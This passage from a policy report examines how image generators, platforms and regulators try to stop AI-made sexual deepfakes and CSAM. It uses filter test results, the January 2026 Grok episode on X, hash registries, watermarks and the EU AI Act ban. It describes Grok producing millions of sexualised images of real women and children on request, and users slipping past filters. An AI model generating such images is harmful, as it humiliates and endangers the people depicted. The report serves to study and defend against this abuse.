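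Hosted generators receive the original photograph and the instruction, which are especially useful for stopping fake intimate images of adults. A social platform that receives only the finished fake has to work out whether the picture is real and whether the person shown agreed to it. The hosted service can't establish consent either, but it receives the request to undress someone in a photograph, and it can refuse all such requests while losing few legitimate uses.

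Mistakes also do less harm here. If an output classifier blocks a harmless picture, the user loses it, but no stranger has to look at it and nobody comes under suspicion. A service can therefore block pictures at a loose threshold and report users only at a strict one, after human review, which would avoid a repeat of Amazon's million retracted reports.

The account check is often the weakest stage. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a nudification service that asks only for an email address and gives new users their first few pictures free. A user banned from such a service could return within minutes. Requiring a payment card makes that harder and gives police a lead.

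A hosted service can use its logs to trace an image only while it keeps them. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E have to delete user data within 30 days unless they anonymise it or need it for legal or security reasons. If a victim discovers a fake a year later, the service may no longer be able to trace it.

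An invented example shows why several imperfect stages can work better together. If the prompt filter stops 70% of abusive requests, the model refuses half of the rest and the output classifier catches 70% of what remains, the share that succeeds is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045, or 4.5%

A user who tries ten times has a 37% chance of getting at least one image. If the service closes the account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to 13%. These figures hold only if the stages fail independently. A request that gets past one filter may well get past the next, so real protection would probably be weaker.

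### How well the filters work

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. It tested five downloadable image models on harmful prompts with their external filters switched off, and eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures. Of the pictures made from sexually explicit prompts, 47.6% were sexual, ranging from 32% to 66% across models. The models' own limitations therefore prevented about half of the requested sexual images, and external filters would have had to catch the rest.

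They then ran three automated moderation tools on the same 1,500 pictures, about 183 of which were sexual. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Sexual pictures caught | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 98.2% | 30.4% | about 56 | about 1 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | about 129 | about 71 |
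| Google's ShieldGemma | 10.0% | 20.1% | about 37 | about 331 |

OpenAI's tool was almost never wrong when it flagged a picture, but it missed more than two-thirds of the sexual ones, perhaps largely because its threshold was too high. Given a random sexual picture and a random non-sexual one, the tool would score the sexual one higher 92% of the time, so a hosted service could catch many more by lowering the threshold. ShieldGemma's scores were no better than chance on this measure, so changing its threshold would not help.

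Hateful pictures were harder to detect. OpenAI's tool caught 4.3% of them and Amazon's 6.8%. ShieldGemma caught 56%, but fewer than a quarter of the pictures it flagged were hateful. Whether a symbol or slogan is hateful often depends on the rest of the scene, and the human raters agreed less about these pictures.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested separate tools, not a complete hosted service with prompt filters and account bans. They also counted mildly sexual pictures as unsafe and did not test for CSAM or consent. Their results are a reason to doubt that an output classifier is enough on its own, but they don't show how often a well-run service fails.

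Some hosted tools have no filter. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of the nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of the tools AI Forensics examined had any moderation.

A company's own totals of blocked requests, banned accounts and reports don't show what share of abusive requests its controls catch. Ten thousand blocked requests could be nearly all the abusive ones or a tenth of them, because the total leaves out every request the filters missed. One person with five accounts also counts as five bans. NCMEC's figure of over 30,000 reports in 2025 about users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt shows that services catch some of these attempts, but not what share. To estimate that share, a company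 would have to take a random sample of the pictures it released, have trained staff check them, and publish the number of abusive ones they found.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot that can generate images, is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the platform X. xAI could therefore see the original photograph, the request, the result and the public post, and could have acted at every stage.

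According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs by writing a request to Grok's public account, which posted the new picture publicly. Many users asked it to remove the clothes of women and children or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that interest in Grok's image generation surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

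Three organisations estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January, before the surge ended.

| Source | Pictures examined | Result | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | at least 41% sexualised images of women | 1.8 million in nine days |
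| CCDH | 20,000 | 65% sexualised images of adults or children | 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000 | 53% with people in minimal clothing, of which 81% showed women | none |

Multiplying the two AI Forensics percentages gives 43% for women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH's figure is higher, but it also includes men and children and counts any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear.

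The newspaper's figure may well be too low. The newspaper probably identified sexual images with OpenAI's moderation tool, which its article links to. That tool missed most sexual pictures in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, though the newspaper's settings and images may have been different.

CCDH's estimate for children is much less certain than its estimate for all sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images sampled were sexualised. Only 101 were sexualised images of children. Scaling up from 101 gives about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't allow for mistakes about age.

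Not all of these images were CSAM in the legal sense. CCDH included children in swimwear in its definition and did not assess each picture against the law, though *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. None of the three estimates measured consent, so the totals for adults are not counts of NCII. Some people will have altered photographs of themselves or made pictures that show no real person.

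### What the restrictions changed

Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account in early January contained an admission of "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its engineers knew, but X tightened the controls twice. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. About a week later it said that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

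Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private. Those images attract less attention, but the user can save them and post them anywhere.

The best later measurement is from Fontana and colleagues, who found a figure of about 3% for February and March. That is far below the earlier estimates of 41% and 65%, but those counted all sexualised images, while Fontana and colleagues counted only non-consensual images of real people, so the gap can't be used to measure the restrictions' effect. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images that were still on the Grok platform in June.

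Removing the January images should have been fairly easy, because a single account had posted them and the company could have listed every one. Yet 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images also remained available through a direct link after X had removed the post. The failure therefore lay in what the company chose to build and how quickly it acted. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

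### The regulators' response

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations within weeks, and several countries banned Grok, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its investigation on 14 October.

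As of 3 December, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, although it was built into the platform. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should make clear that platforms must include integrated services in their assessments.

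The surge lasted about nine days, and the EU investigation has lasted most of a year. A fine may persuade a company to test its next feature more carefully, but it comes too late to protect the people in the pictures. The bans and public outcry put pressure on X much sooner, although nobody has shown which of them led it to act.

### Registering images as a generator makes them

The company that generates an image could make it recognisable from its first upload by calculating a perceptual hash before giving the picture to the user. Singhi and colleagues propose a shared registry that would work as follows:

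1. The generator calculates a 96-bit hash of each picture, encrypts it, signs it and adds it to the registry.
2. A platform that wants to check an upload calculates and encrypts its hash in the same way.
3. The registry compares the two while both remain encrypted.
4. Several independent organisations together decrypt the result, which gives the most likely source of the picture.
5. If nothing matches, a detector estimates whether AI made the picture.

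The encryption prevents any one organisation from reading the hashes, which could reveal something about the user's picture or prompt. The hash function, DinoHash, is based on the image model DINOv2.

Such a registry would be large enough to produce many false matches. Grok alone would have added more than four million entries in nine days, about a third as many as NCMEC's entire list. If the hashes of unrelated pictures agree on each bit only by chance, two 96-bit hashes will differ in 20 bits or fewer about once in 270 million comparisons. With a billion entries, an unregistered photograph would produce three or four false matches on average. Lowering the limit to 14 bits would reduce that to about one false match for every 2,800 photographs, but the registry would miss more edited copies.

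A registry entry shows a platform which service made a picture but, unlike an entry on an abuse list, does not mean that anyone has judged the picture abusive. If the generator had detected abuse, it should have blocked the picture. When a victim complains about an image that got through, the service can use the registry to find the account that made it and any other pictures made from the same photograph. Reviewers can then add the hashes of all these pictures to a list such as StopNCII's. In the earlier example of 500 separate images, this could let platforms block hundreds of fakes after one complaint, provided the user had not already posted them.

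### Watermarks

A watermark stores information in the image itself, so a platform can read it without searching a registry. Singhi and colleagues say that compression, screenshots and other routine changes can damage the watermark. They also criticise C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file, because the signature stops being valid once anyone alters the image.

One method, Stable Signature, trains the model to watermark every image it generates. The watermark can identify individual users only if the company keeps a separate version of the model's weights for each user, which is impractical for a service with millions of customers.

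A false watermark could be more dangerous than a missing one. If someone with access to a watermarking model added its mark to a photograph of real abuse, investigators might think the child was not real. Police should therefore treat a watermark as a clue to how an image was made, never as proof that no child is in danger.

Both methods need wide participation. Generators must mark or register their pictures, platforms must check for the marks, and someone must run the registry and handle complaints. People who run open-weight models on their own computers have no reason to take part, so the absence of a mark would not show that a picture was real. AI detectors can catch some unmarked pictures, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that detectors trained only on harmless pictures were less confident about explicit ones. One detector's average score fell from 87.6% on safe synthetic pictures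 to 79.9% on the most extreme. A version also trained on social media pictures, including explicit ones, scored 97.3% on the extreme pictures.

Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, reports that EU law now requires generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, and that systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start.

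### Why a label does not undo the harm

Labels work against deception by, for example, stopping a voter from believing an invented scene or saving an investigator time. But an intimate deepfake can humiliate someone even if it is labeled and every viewer knows it is fake.

The Grok images are a clear example of the limits of labelling. The chatbot's own account posted them, so anyone who saw them there knew that AI had made them, but the women pictured still objected. "Immediately delete this", one wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself, adding that she had not given permission. Her complaint was about what the picture showed and who could see it, which a label would not have changed.

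A label could cause harm if a platform treated it as a reason to leave an abusive image online. Labeling mainly helps to trace the maker of such images and find copies, but preventing the harm requires the generator to refuse the request.

### The EU prohibition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made that refusal a legal matter in the EU by amending the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but companies had until 2 December to comply with the new bans.

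INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, explains the ban on systems that make CSAM, which is in Article 5(1)(bb). A provider may not offer a system in either of two situations:

- the provider specifically intends the system to generate or alter CSAM
- CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

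Deliberately using an AI system to make such material is also prohibited. A parallel ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its yearly global revenue, according to Faisal.

The second situation matters most for general-purpose image generators, because their developers do not intend them to make CSAM. All of its conditions have to apply, so a service with adequate safeguards stays within the law even if a user occasionally gets past them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. These examples don't specify how well a safeguard has to work. For instance, a classifier that catches 30% of sexual images is a form of abuse detection but would be hard to call adequate.

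With open-weight models, it is harder to say what counts as a significant modification. Training a model on new pictures probably does. Switching off a separate filter takes far less effort, and if it does not count, a developer who relies on such a filter could be responsible for what the model produces without it. Adding a small adapter file made by somebody else falls between the two. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It will need to settle cases like these in the guidelines.

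The new ban might not have covered much of what Grok produced in January, because its rule on images of adults concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and many of the pictures showed women in bikinis. Such pictures can still be degrading, and the Digital Services Act may apply to their spread, but the ban does not clearly apply to the system that made them.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, online. The one-in-six figure also includes leftover search results and sites that placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's portrait. The researchers recommend extending the ban to these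 "gateway" sites and to the misuse of open-weight models.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needs new rules when it has not fully enforced the existing ones. Her doubts about enforcement are reasonable, since the Grok investigation remains open. But the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found most of the harm on small sites, often outside the EU. A ban on the tools themselves gives authorities a clearer case against those sites than the older law did, although fines will be hard to collect from anonymous operators abroad.

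Regulators may find it easier to reach the companies that distribute and advertise nudification services. The European Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on the day the ban began, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Their app stores and advertising systems have brought customers to these services.

In June 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed on a revised criminal law directive that covers AI-generated CSAM and systems designed or adapted to make it. Both sides still have to adopt it formally, and each country then has to write it into national law.

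### Authorised testing

A developer can't easily prove that its safeguards are adequate without trying to make the forbidden images, and a successful attempt could be a crime. Creţu and colleagues therefore tested filters with pictures of children wearing glasses. Such substitutes show whether a model can combine two ideas, but not whether a particular service would refuse a request for CSAM.

The EU ban includes a limited defence for people who do not act "without right" under national law. INHOPE explains that this can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. Because the defence depends on national law, a test that is legal in one member state may be illegal in another.

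In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations as authorised testers. These testers could check whether a model can produce CSAM or NCII without themselves committing an offence. The proposal was an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Child-protection organisations already have staff trained to assess such images and secure systems to hold them, which most developers lack.

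Authorised testers could measure how often abusive requests succeed, which companies' totals of blocks and bans don't show. If 3,000 varied attempts all failed, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would succeed. A service that received a million abusive requests a year could still produce up to 1,000 abusive images at that rate. The result would apply only to the version tested. Grok's output changed within days when X added a feature, so testers would need to repeat their work before each major release.
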